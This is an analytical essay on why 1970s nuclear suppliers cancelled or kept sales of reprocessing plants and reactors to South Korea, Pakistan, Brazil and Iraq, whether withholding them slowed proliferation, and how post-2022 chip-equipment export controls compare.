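Governments mostly gave up sales that were cheap to lose or that other business could replace. France risked little in South Korea. West Germany renounced future sales of reprocessing plants but kept the Brazilian order that its reactor industry needed. Pakistan is harder to explain, because France cancelled a signed contract there and endangered some of its other trade. Scholars have also explained such decisions by military power, friendship, cooperation between the great powers, American pressure and domestic politics. These explanations lead to different predictions about which sales a supplier would give up. The reactor that France sold to Iraq in the same years, and did not cancel, helps distinguish between them.

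### Which suppliers had reason to fear a new bomb?

Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, argues in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), a summary of his book of the same name, that the spread of nuclear weapons threatens powerful states more than weak ones. He calls a state powerful if it could invade the country that might get the bomb. Once that country has nuclear weapons, the stronger state can no longer safely invade it or credibly threaten to. A regional nuclear crisis may also pull the stronger state in, and its allies need its protection less if they have their own bombs. A state that could never have invaded does not suffer these harms, and may even benefit if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

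Kroenig concludes that a supplier is more likely to help a buyer under three conditions:

- The supplier could not invade the buyer anyway.
- The two countries share an enemy.
- The supplier does not rely on a superpower for its own security, and so can afford to anger one.

Kroenig tested these conditions on a new dataset of sensitive transfers. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a journal article that preceded the book, reports that the supplier's strategic position mattered most and that the data did not support economic explanations. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) lists twelve countries that received sensitive help between 1945 and 2000. Kroenig counts as sensitive any help with designing or building a bomb, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. At least two sources had to confirm each case.

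American officials reasoned similarly. In a July 1974 paper, now published by the National Security Archive, two of them warned that nuclear weapons would make other countries feel more independent, "complicating international diplomacy and diminishing American influence". Kroenig's theory therefore helps explain why Washington led the campaign against the sales.

Kroenig's theory explains the French and West German responses less well. Neither country could have invaded South Korea, Pakistan or Brazil, so the theory implies that both would have gone ahead with every sale. The old Gaullist view that more nuclear states would help France matches the interest Kroenig attributes to weaker states. But the French foreign ministry had turned against that view by 1976, even though France's military reach had hardly changed.

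The prediction that countries under superpower protection will be more cautious exporters also fails. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and relied on American protection, while France had its own arsenal, yet West Germany kept its contract and France gave up two. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets* quotes Kroenig's advice to officials that nuclear umbrellas can reduce the supply of nuclear technology as well as the demand for it. Hilfrich describes nearly the reverse in Bonn, where Schmidt's government was content to leave the military side of the Brazilian deal to its "superpower patron". A protected country may worry less about new nuclear states because it expects its protector to deal with them. But the United States never threatened to withdraw its protection over Brazil, so the case does not show how West Germany would have responded to such a threat.

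Kroenig's data are also not well suited to explaining why suppliers held back, because they don't show which suppliers gave up a deal they had already made. His list of countries that received help includes Pakistan, from France starting in 1974, and Brazil, from West Germany starting in 1979, but not South Korea. Including Pakistan is defensible, because France had handed over knowledge before it cancelled, but it means that a sale France stopped counts as a sale. South Korea signed a contract and lost it, yet it looks the same in the data as a country that never asked for a plant.

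Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy who reviewed the book, found the theory convincing for French help to Israel around 1960. Both countries saw Egypt as an enemy, and open archives show who made the decisions and why. He found it less convincing for Pakistan's later exports, where it is unclear whether the government or individuals were in charge. He pointed out that a sum that is small for a state may be very tempting to a person, so national income is a poor guide to economic motives.

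The same objection applies to companies. West Germany's contract with Brazil was tiny relative to the national economy but vital to the German reactor industry. A statistical test based on the wealth or trade of whole countries could easily miss a motive to support one industry.

### Did suppliers help their friends?

Matthew Fuhrmann, another American political scientist, studied civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, most of which cover ordinary reactors, fuel and research. Kroenig reports that Fuhrmann also found strategic motives mattered more than economic ones or international norms. Fuhrmann argues that suppliers use nuclear trade to strengthen their friends and the enemies of their enemies.

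Political friendship accounts for many of the original offers. Brazil's military government was firmly anti-communist, South Korea was an American ally, and France wanted good relations with oil producers and other Muslim countries. Friendship explains the cancellations less well, because the friendships had not ended. France was still discussing missiles and Mirage aircraft with Pakistan after it had stopped the sale of the reprocessing plant. South Korea was as much a friend of the West when its deal was cancelled in January 1976 as when it had signed the contract nine months earlier.

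In a later article, Kroenig compared two explanations for why governments oppose new nuclear states. One is that they object most when the new nuclear state is an enemy and less when it is a friend. The other, his own, is that they object most when its bomb would limit what their own forces could do. American policy in the 1970s seems to fit his explanation better. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea, an ally with some 40,000 American troops on its soil, but kept selling reactor fuel to India after India's 1974 nuclear test. However, South Korea also depended more on American loans, so the United States may have pressed hardest where it expected to succeed.

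### What happens when the great powers cooperate?

A third group of explanations concerns the market as a whole. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear technology spreads when many suppliers compete for customers, because a buyer can use rival offers to get a lower price, a better product and looser conditions. The number of possible auctions rises quickly with the number of suppliers. If there are ten suppliers and a buyer invites bids from four at a time, it can choose among 210 groups of bidders.

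Before 1974, India used competition among nuclear suppliers to its advantage. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic energy commission accepted an invitation to Moscow. India then let the Americans hear about Soviet offers. It also let Britain learn of its talks with France. A British diplomat had already worried in 1951 that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor in 1955. By Gheorghe's account, India got a better reactor than France had offered, with more control over it.

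The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", want to prevent new nuclear states from emerging because they have the most to lose from them. She argues that their best tool is a suppliers' cartel that restricts what members sell and on what terms. A single dominant power can organise one most easily, two powers can manage it if their rivalry is mild, and several hostile powers will probably fail. In her account, hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union left the market open from 1945 until 1974, détente then allowed the two countries to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and American dominance made the group stronger after 1991.

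To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using documents from twenty archives and sources in eight languages. She compared the numbers of suppliers and sales in each period with the number of countries seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons, and examined India, South Korea and Romania in detail. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1974, as she expected.

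Early (2020), reviewing her work in *Article Review 136*, describes it as an explanation at the level of the international system. It explains why so many suppliers became stricter in the same few years, and why a buyer that France turned away could not easily get a reprocessing plant from the Soviet Union. Its main limitation is that it does not explain why suppliers in the same international system acted differently. In 1977, when there were still two superpowers with a fairly mild rivalry, West Germany sent blueprints to Brazil while France decided to stop the sale to Pakistan.

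Gheorghe also overstates what the suppliers' group agreed to. She writes that the great powers demanded that members refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that lacked them, but under the guidelines members agreed only to exercise "restraint". The moratoria that France and West Germany declared separately did more to close the market than the guidelines did.

Her Romanian case shows that even the French moratorium had gaps. Romania wanted hot cells, shielded chambers where technicians can handle used fuel and separate small amounts of plutonium. It negotiated with an American company and also approached Britain, France, Sweden and West Germany. In 1978, more than a year after France had renounced sales of reprocessing plants, a French company won the order by offering a much lower price and less intrusive inspections. It undercut its American rival much as exporters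 had done before 1974. Romanian scientists later used the cells to extract plutonium. Kroenig's list also includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing from 1980. France seems to have stopped selling plants but not laboratory equipment.

Gheorghe writes that American diplomats, by "pounding their fist on the table", got France to promise to withdraw its offer to South Korea if someone compensated it. In the usual account, France promised only that it would not object if South Korea cancelled. American pressure on the seller was decisive if Gheorghe is right, whereas in the usual account Washington had to defeat the plan in Seoul. Evidence that President Giscard was holding up approval by December 1975 gives her version some support but does not show that he was keeping a promise to the Americans.

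### What could Washington offer or withhold?

An explanation based on alliances predicts that suppliers and buyers will give way when the United States controls something they need. American officials tried nearly everything they had:

| Means of pressure | How Washington used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor finance | Threatened to withhold a $249 million loan from South Korea | South Korea cancelled |
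| Nuclear technology | Offered South Korea training and help with making reactor fuel | Part of the settlement |
| Reactor fuel | Offered Brazil a guaranteed supply; held back deliveries to Europe | Brazil and West Germany kept their contract |
| Arms | Offered Pakistan 110 attack aircraft | Pakistan refused |
| Aid | Cut off aid and military sales to Pakistan | Pakistan refused |
| Help for French nuclear forces | Considered a computer sale and further assistance | Effect on the Pakistani sale unclear |
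| The alliance itself | Drafted a warning to South Korea about damaged relations | No explicit threat to withdraw protection |

Threatening to take away a loan that South Korea was counting on worked better than offering Pakistan something new. Gheorghe argues that sanctions and threats are likely to fail if the buyer can still find a willing supplier. American pressure on South Korea therefore worked partly because suppliers cooperated, since the loan would have mattered less if France or Canada had offered easier terms.

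Cleary, who compared South Korea, Pakistan, Brazil and Iran, judges the American record mixed. Washington did not consistently put nonproliferation first, because it had other interests in each country. In his view, a government's decision about making nuclear fuel also depended more on basic conditions than on American diplomacy. Pakistan's case supports this, since aircraft and aid were a poor substitute for a bomb when India, its larger neighbour, had just tested one.

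The United States has since lost much of its leverage as a nuclear supplier. It no longer dominates the trade in reactors and enriched fuel, and buyers can find credit elsewhere. When Saudi Arabia announced plans for nuclear power in 2018, it could negotiate with the United States, China, Russia, France and South Korea, which had become an exporter itself. Gheorghe warned that if China offered looser terms, the others would be tempted to relax theirs.

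American conditions have become harder to impose for the same reason. The United States persuaded the United Arab Emirates to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for nuclear cooperation, a condition known as the "gold standard". After the 2015 agreement that let Iran continue enriching uranium, the Emirates announced that they no longer felt bound by this condition. Saudi Arabia has refused to accept it.

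This decline had already begun in the 1970s, as Brazil's turn to West Germany showed, so the contrast with the present is limited, but it still matters. The United States can still offer arms, aid and protection, but arms and aid failed in Pakistan, and its success in South Korea relied on reactors and loans.

### Did money or domestic politics decide?

The simplest explanation is commercial. Suppliers give up a sale when the loss is small, when someone compensates them, or when they can earn more another way. This fits France's behaviour in South Korea, where it hoped for reactor orders, and West Germany's in Brazil, where it had far more to lose.

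Gheorghe adds that suppliers cared more about market share than profit, which would explain why they fought for contracts that looked like poor deals. In 1968, when Canada was preparing an especially generous offer to Romania, the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" Canada won the order. West Germany's attachment to the Brazilian contract also makes more sense if Kraftwerk Union needed it to stay in business, whatever the profit on each reactor.

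Commercial motives do not explain why the suppliers were discussing restraint, because a government interested only in money would have had no reason to give up even a small sale until someone else objected. They also explain the Pakistan case poorly, because France had no business there to replace the sale it lost.

The domestic explanation is that policy depended on who controlled exports inside each government. India's test gave officials who already distrusted nuclear exports a strong new argument, and policy changed where they gained power. In France, Giscard took control of nuclear exports from Chirac and the atomic energy commission in the autumn of 1976. In West Germany, dissenters in the Foreign Office lost to trade officials and a chancellor worried about jobs, so the Brazilian contract survived.

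The United States also went back on promises after its leadership changed. In June 1974, a month after India's test, President Nixon promised power reactors to Egypt and Israel. American officials were alarmed, and one told colleagues that nonproliferation had lost high-level support under Nixon. Negotiators drafted agreements with both countries in 1976, but by the end of the decade, after two changes of president, neither had received a power reactor.

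The evidence for this explanation is archival and strongest on timing. France signed its contracts with Pakistan and South Korea within a year of India's test, so the test by itself did not stop French exports. Restraint came only after the decision-makers had been replaced or had changed their minds. But three governments are too few to support a general rule, and the French presidential files that could confirm Giscard's reasons remain closed.

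### Why did France go ahead in Iraq?

In 1976 Iraq ordered a large research reactor, Osirak, from France, and laboratories for handling radioactive materials from Italy. Chirac's government had pursued the reactor sale and the sale to Pakistan under the same policy, partly to help pay for imported oil.

Osirak gave Iraq two possible routes to a bomb. France was to fuel the reactor with weapons-grade uranium, which Iraq might have diverted directly to a weapon. Iraq could also have placed natural uranium in the reactor to make plutonium, then tried to separate the plutonium in the Italian laboratories. Both routes would have been difficult under the IAEA inspections Iraq had accepted as a member of the NPT, and both would have yielded only small amounts of material at first.

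French officials saw the problem with the fuel and later offered Iraq a low-enriched substitute, nicknamed "caramel", that would have been useless in a weapon. Iraq refused it, and in 1980 France began sending the weapons-grade fuel. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating. Kroenig describes the reactor as the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme at the time.

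France proposed safer versions of its deals to both Pakistan and Iraq, and both refused. France treated Pakistan's refusal as a reason to stop but carried on with the Iraqi deal. Giscard was president throughout, and Chirac had left office in August 1976, so a change in who controlled French exports cannot by itself explain why only one contract ended.

Several differences could explain why France cancelled Pakistan's reprocessing plant but not Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq sold France oil, which Pakistan could not do. Iraq had also joined the NPT, so cancelling its reactor would have punished a member that had accepted inspections. Under the suppliers' guidelines, a research reactor was an ordinary export, while a reprocessing plant was sensitive technology. The main American campaigns of those years were against the plants for South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Brazil, so France had less to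 gain in Washington by stopping Osirak.

The argument about the type of technology has some force, but it would have sounded weak after 1974, when India tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Kroenig's definition of sensitive help excludes research reactors, so his list records Italy as Iraq's supplier in 1976 and leaves out France. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* presents Brazil and Iraq as latecomers that faced suppliers acting together, but both still obtained a great deal after 1974, Brazil from West Germany and Iraq from France and Italy.

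### How well do the explanations fit?

| Explanation | South Korea: plant cancelled | Pakistan: plant cancelled | Brazil: contract kept | Iraq: reactor sale went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's military reach | Fails: France could not invade | Fails: France could not invade | Fits | Fits |
| Friendship and shared enemies | Fails: a friendly buyer lost out | Unclear: relations stayed good | Fits | Fits |
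| Great-power cooperation | Fits | Fits | Fails: blueprints went in 1977 | Fits: it permits reactors |
| American pressure | Fits | Fails with Pakistan; unclear with France | Fails | No clear test |
| Commerce | Fits: small loss, larger sales to come | Fails: no replacement business | Fits | Fits: oil and exports |
| Domestic politics | Partly: Giscard hesitated before Chirac left | Fits | Fits: the dissenters lost | Fails: the sale outlived Chirac |

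Commerce and great-power cooperation each fit three of the four cases. Commerce cannot explain why France gave up the Pakistani plant, and cooperation between the superpowers cannot explain why West Germany kept the Brazilian contract. The two explanations are compatible, because forgoing a sale costs a supplier less when its competitors cooperate by doing the same.

Kroenig's conditions do little to explain the differences among these four sales. France and West Germany were both too far away to invade any of the buyers, and West Germany, which relied more on American protection, was less willing to give way. Four cases can't refute his theory, though, because he claims only that his conditions make a sale more or less likely.

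Commerce is also the easiest explanation to overuse, because almost any decision looks profitable if the analyst counts future orders, reputation and good relations. I have therefore been reluctant to treat France's hopes for American favours as a commercial reason for cancelling its export deal with Pakistan.

### Causes that pointed the same way

In South Korea's case, the threat to the American loan, Canada's demands and Giscard's doubts all came within a few months. Each was a reason to cancel the deal, and there were commercial reasons too. No surviving document shows what would have happened if one of these had been absent.

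The reasons for the decision on Pakistan are even harder to separate, because Giscard's new export council, Carter's pressure, West Germany's renunciation and the coup against Bhutto all came within a year. *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar 2018) describes French and West German nuclear exports as serving both commercial and strategic interests, and both probably influenced the decision to stop as well.

Two other French decisions add a little evidence about motives. France stopped a reprocessing sale to Taiwan without any American request, which suggests that it had its own doubts about some buyers. But it also had relations with Beijing to protect, so nonproliferation was not its only motive. In October 1976 it refused to sell a reprocessing plant to Iran, a treaty member with plenty of oil and large reactor orders to place. That refusal is hard to explain on commercial grounds, and it came soon after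 Giscard's council began its work. Together with the Pakistan case, it is the best evidence that French leaders had come to see reprocessing plants as dangerous in themselves. The Osirak sale suggests that their concern did not yet extend to research reactors.

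## Did withholding the plants slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Pakistan built nuclear weapons using enriched uranium instead of the plutonium that the French plant would have separated. South Korea gave up its weapons programme. Brazil never built a bomb, but it secretly developed its own centrifuges. Losing a plant could set back a country's work on plutonium by decades, but it delayed a bomb only while the government had no other source of fissile material.

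### Pakistan without the French plant

From 1974 to 1978, American intelligence analysts assumed that Pakistan would make its bomb from plutonium. They hardly considered that it might enrich uranium, and according to some accounts they thought it incapable of doing so. The forecasts described in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) therefore depended heavily on the French sale:

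| Date of forecast | When Pakistan could have a bomb | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | Not before 1980 | With extensive foreign help |
| December 1975 | As early as 1978 | With a reprocessing plant |
| April 1978 | "Many years away", perhaps a decade or longer | French sale in doubt |
| January 1979 | Plutonium device by 1982; test of a uranium bomb by 1983 or, more likely, 1984 | French sale cancelled |

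The plant at Chashma was the right size for the used fuel from Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi. The plant and the reactor were both to be under IAEA safeguards, so to get plutonium for weapons from them, Pakistan would have had to divert fuel without the inspectors noticing or openly break its agreements.

Comparing the 1975 and 1979 forecasts suggests that losing the plant delayed a plutonium bomb by about four years, but neither forecast date was realistic. In December 1975 the sale still lacked a safeguards agreement, so the plant could hardly have been working by 1978. Without French help, Pakistan then took far longer to produce plutonium than the analysts expected. Its plutonium stockpile, about 0.58 tonnes at the start of 2024, came from four reactors at Khushab, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. The Institute for Science and International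 Security reports that the first reactor started up only in April 1998.

The Chashma plant remained an "empty shell" for decades. Satellite images from 2007 showed that work had resumed, and in 2015 the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan's Chashma reprocessing plant may be completed* reported signs that Pakistan might have finished it. If the French would have completed the plant in the early 1980s, their withdrawal delayed it by about thirty years.

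Pakistan got a bomb much sooner with enriched uranium than it would have with plutonium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco in the Netherlands and organised a network to buy the parts. The Dutch already suspected him of spying in 1975, about two years before France decided to stop the sale of its reprocessing plant. By January 1979, American intelligence thought Pakistan might have acquired the main components it lacked and could be enriching uranium by 1982.

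The cancellation therefore probably delayed Pakistan's first bomb by a few years at most. At the start of 2024 Pakistan had about 5.3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. By the IAEA's measure, this is enough for roughly 190 bombs if it is 90 per cent enriched, and Pakistan's plutonium is enough for about 70. The Swedish research institute SIPRI estimated that Pakistan had about 170 warheads in January 2026, according to The Tribune.

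### The parts that no list covered

Khan's network avoided the suppliers' trigger list by ordering ordinary industrial goods, a few at a time, from companies in several countries. Pakistan bought some of its inverters from the British operations of Emerson Electric, an American company. British officials were slow to take the purchases seriously and acted too late to stop a shipment. Britain did not announce a ban on inverter exports until November 1978.

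By then Pakistan had much of what it needed. Nonproarchive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a British file, records that the buyer already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, engineers trained to repair them, and enough information to get more from an ordinary electronics manufacturer. Pakistan soon learned to make its own copies.

The United States sent a warning to twelve governments that month. According to the National Security Archive (2011), this was the first of about 300 such requests by August 1981. Sweden worried about how to control goods that were not on the trigger list. A West German diplomat was confident his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there.

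Richard Williamson, an official at the American arms control agency, reviewed the campaign in August 1981. He considered it relatively successful against enrichment and less so against reprocessing. It had stopped centrifuge rotors from Switzerland, for example, and some metal centrifuge bellows from France, although 1,000 bellows got through. His agency had helped to run the campaign, so he had reason to judge it favorably, and Pakistan later succeeded with enrichment before reprocessing. But the campaign aimed partly to make Pakistan manufacture parts that it would otherwise have bought, and having to do so probably delayed it.

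Khan's network spread centrifuge technology beyond Pakistan when it began to sell as well as buy. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network's exports came to light between 2002 and 2004, a decade after the suppliers had agreed to control dual-use goods.

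### Brazil builds its own centrifuges

West Germany withheld only centrifuges from Brazil. Brazil accepted jet-nozzle enrichment technology instead, but it failed. Safeguards on the German technology severely limited Brazilian scientists' experiments with it. According to the Wilson Center, a former adviser to Brazil's National Security Council told interviewers that foreign obstacles to acquiring nuclear fuel-cycle technology led President Geisel to authorise a secret "parallel" programme in 1978.

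Brazil wanted this unsafeguarded programme to produce an enrichment process, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives. To develop them, it bought material and know-how on the international market and cooperated with countries including Argentina, China and Iraq.

A West German company also helped Brazil make centrifuges, ten years after Bonn had refused to sell it any. In 1985 H+H Metalform applied for a licence to export a metal-forming machine for Brazil's centrifuge programme. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that the company concealed the machine's purpose by writing that it would make tubes of three diameters.

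Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium. The refusal to sell it centrifuges probably delayed this by several years, but there is no good way to estimate how many, because the two governments never agreed on a schedule for a centrifuge plant. In 1975, American intelligence thought Brazil could have a nuclear device by 1980. Brazil still had none when military rule ended in 1985, and it joined the NPT in 1998.

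### South Korea ends its programme

South Korea is the clearest success, although its weapons programme lacked more than the French plant. The CIA's 1978 study, which the Nautilus Institute describes, found that the warhead design group of about fifty people had apparently made little progress, which it blamed on "internal squabbling and technical incompetence". These poor results and American pressure made President Park more willing to suspend the programme in December 1976.

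Some of the work continued. Missile engineers resumed their project in September 1977, and the warhead designers moved to research on high explosives, which would also have been useful for a bomb. South Korea had bought lasers that suggested an interest in another way of enriching uranium. But by June 1978 the CIA had found no evidence that the country was designing a weapon or trying to acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants.

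By then South Korea could get a reprocessing plant only by building one itself, and the United States and Canada still held vetoes over its used fuel. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980, badly wanted the Reagan administration's support, and in 1981 he scrapped what remained of the weapons programme.

In 1975 American intelligence thought South Korea could have a nuclear device by 1979. South Korea never built one, so there is no delay to measure. But because it lost the French plant, Park had no stock of plutonium when he suspended the programme, which would have made it harder to restart quickly.

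South Korea has remained interested in enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use. It now has 26 power reactors but imports all its enriched uranium, 45 per cent of it from Russia in 2024, according to *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026). Two of its oldest nuclear power plants will run out of space for used fuel by the early 2030s. South Koreans still complain, as they did in 1975, that Washington lets Japan reprocess but not them.

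A new nuclear agreement in 2015 left the question open. Robert Einhorn, who had been the chief American negotiator, described Washington's answer as "not now" rather than "no, never". In 2021 the South Korean government reported that a ten-year joint study of a reprocessing method was largely inconclusive.

In November 2025 a joint statement by President Donald Trump and President Lee Jae Myung seemed to reopen discussion of enrichment and reprocessing. It also gave American approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines. Lee's government quickly assembled a negotiating team, but American policymakers were more hesitant. Orta thinks Washington is unlikely to give advance approval for either technology at this stage.

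### What larger studies found

Evidence from three countries cannot show how many other governments decided not to seek a bomb at all. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) looked for this effect in data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He also compiled a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

Miller found that sanctions had not stopped programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions had deterred governments from starting new ones since Congress made it credible in the late 1970s. Countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose, so they tend not to start. The governments that go ahead anyway are mostly isolated, so sanctions hurt them less. Judging the policy only by the sanctions Washington imposed therefore makes it look less effective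 than it is.

This fits Pakistan, where Bhutto decided to seek a bomb in 1972, several years before Congress passed the laws that cut off aid. But deterrence is hard to prove, because a programme that a government chose not to start leaves little evidence. Its effect is also hard to separate from other changes in these years, when more countries were joining the NPT and suppliers were tightening their rules. Miller's results are also about punishing buyers rather than refusing to sell to them.

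Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, however, found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, based on more than 8,000 yearly observations of countries between 1945 and 2012. A tactic's effect on the target's sense of security mattered most. This finding and the more encouraging one could both be right if threats deter governments that have not started a weapons program but make those that have started one feel a greater need for a bomb.

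Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) is the most direct challenge to export controls. Kemp studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries, along with formerly secret British and American government research. He concluded that nearly any country could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that suppliers could control, and that such a programme would be very hard to detect. He therefore argues that policy should concentrate on why governments want weapons.

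*Preventing Illegal Exports*, a study of procurement cases, finds that countries have generally needed more foreign help to enrich uranium than to separate plutonium. The two findings may be compatible, because countries did not always choose to build what they could build alone. Pakistan copied advanced European designs that needed specialised parts, so export controls could slow its programme. They would have done less to slow a programme that used a simpler machine.

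In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) credit American policy as a whole with helping to keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow since 1945, but argue that this policy is becoming less effective. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, refusing to sell a country a plant now delays it less than it would have in the 1970s.

### Did refusing to sell make matters worse?

Patti and Spektor show that Henry Kissinger doubted stricter controls would stop nuclear technology from spreading and feared they would alienate allies. A buyer that cannot get a plant under safeguards may also build one without them, and Brazil offers the best evidence of this. The United States also lost influence in Brazil because it would not supply the first replacement fuel for the Angra 1 reactor without full-scope safeguards. Brazil bought the fuel from Kraftwerk Union instead.

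But Brazil's military government had committed itself to keeping open the option of a nuclear explosive by 1967, before the refusals. It also began the parallel programme while West Germany was still helping it with enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil complained about the safeguards on that help, among other things, so even a sale of centrifuges might not have satisfied it unless they came without inspections.

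The objection is weaker for Pakistan and South Korea. Khan had taken the centrifuge designs before France cancelled the Pakistani plant, so the cancellation cannot have caused the theft. South Korea built no secret reprocessing plant after losing the French one. Selling a plant under safeguards was also risky, because it would have trained specialists who could later build another without inspectors.

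The main argument for withholding the plants is that delay gives governments and their policies time to change. In South Korea, Chun wanted American support more than he wanted to continue Park's weapons programme. Brazil returned to civilian rule before it had a bomb. In both countries the delay helped because the government changed in the meantime, which the suppliers could not have counted on.

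Zia wanted a bomb as much as Bhutto had, so Pakistan's policy survived the change of government. The United States cut off aid over the centrifuge programme in April 1979, but its priorities changed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter offered Pakistan $400 million. Zia dismissed the offer as "peanuts". In July 1982 President Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to confront Zia with evidence of secret nuclear purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. By then Pakistan was a key partner in the war against Soviet forces, and the Reagan administration did not want publicity about the purchases to endanger aid to Pakistan.

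## How do the chip-equipment controls since 2022 compare?

Since October 2022 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, mainly to keep the machines from China. These governments are in a stronger position than the nuclear suppliers were, because very few companies can build the machines and customers need those companies' help to keep them running. But China is a much bigger customer than Pakistan or Brazil was, and the three governments still disagree about how much to withhold.

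### The companies that make the machines

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a film, another prints a pattern on it with light, and a third etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines clean, heat and inspect the disc. The printing step, lithography, largely determines how small the circuits can be, because light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

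A factory without EUV machines can still produce fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several exposures on a DUV machine. This method, multi-patterning, is slower and ruins more chips. Even for older machines, ASML has no competitor in much of the Chinese market, according to *ASML* (2026), an article on the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu. Tokyo Electron of Japan and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are leading suppliers of equipment for the other steps in chipmaking.

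The chipmaking machines under these controls are much harder to copy than a reprocessing plant, which India had built for itself by 1974. They also need constant attention, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in their customers' factories to calibrate them and replace worn parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk. The seller therefore keeps some influence after delivery, as the United States did over countries that needed its reactor fuel.

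### From American rules to allied ones

The United States acted first and alone. It feared that China would use advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles, plan military operations and watch its own citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the first rule. The bureau runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. It restricted chip-making equipment in three ways:

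- Exporters needed a licence to send listed types of advanced equipment to China.
- They also needed a licence for anything else under American jurisdiction if they knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips.
- Americans needed a licence to support such a factory, even if they could not tell what its chips were for.

The restriction on people covered engineers' know-how, which the nuclear suppliers' guidelines had left out.

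By the end of January 2023, news organisations were reporting that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join, as a journalist told the Japanese trade minister in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). The Dutch government informed parliament in March, according to WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023). The rules then followed in stages:

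| Government | Published | In force | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 October 2022 | 7–21 October 2022 | The restrictions above |
| Japan | 23 May 2023 | 23 July 2023 | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
| Netherlands | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Licences for some advanced equipment |
| United States | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | More types of equipment and more destinations |
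| Netherlands | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | Licences for more DUV machines |
| United States | 2 December 2024 | 2–31 December 2024 | 24 types of equipment, and wider control over foreign-made machines |

Neither ally named China in its rules. The Dutch government called its order "country-neutral" (*Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). Japan's rules also apply regardless of destination, according to a translation by CSIS, an American think tank (*Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). Of the 23 types of equipment on Japan's list, eleven are for depositing films and only four are for lithography (IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*).

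Neither government banned sales outright. When the Dutch government extended its controls in 2024, it promised to judge applications one by one (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). American officials' default was to refuse most applications involving advanced Chinese factories.

In December 2024 the United States blacklisted 140 more companies and other organisations and added controls on three types of software (Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024)). China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite exports, the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reported. Few of the nuclear buyers could have retaliated like this, although Iraq's oil may have helped protect its reactor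 order.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, where American export law would not normally apply. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to some foreign goods that rely on American technology. In 2022 Washington used it for advanced chips and supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to chip-making equipment, and the American connection can be remote:

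1. An American company designs a tool for making chips.
2. A factory in another country uses the tool to make an ordinary chip.
3. A company in a third country puts that chip into a machine for making semiconductors.
4. The United States claims the right to decide whether that company may export the machine to China.

American tools are so common that the bureau presumes every chip factory uses at least one. A single chip in a machine is therefore enough to suggest that American law applies. The bureau's presumption puts obligations on other sellers, whereas the nuclear suppliers' similar presumption about copied plants put them on the buyer.

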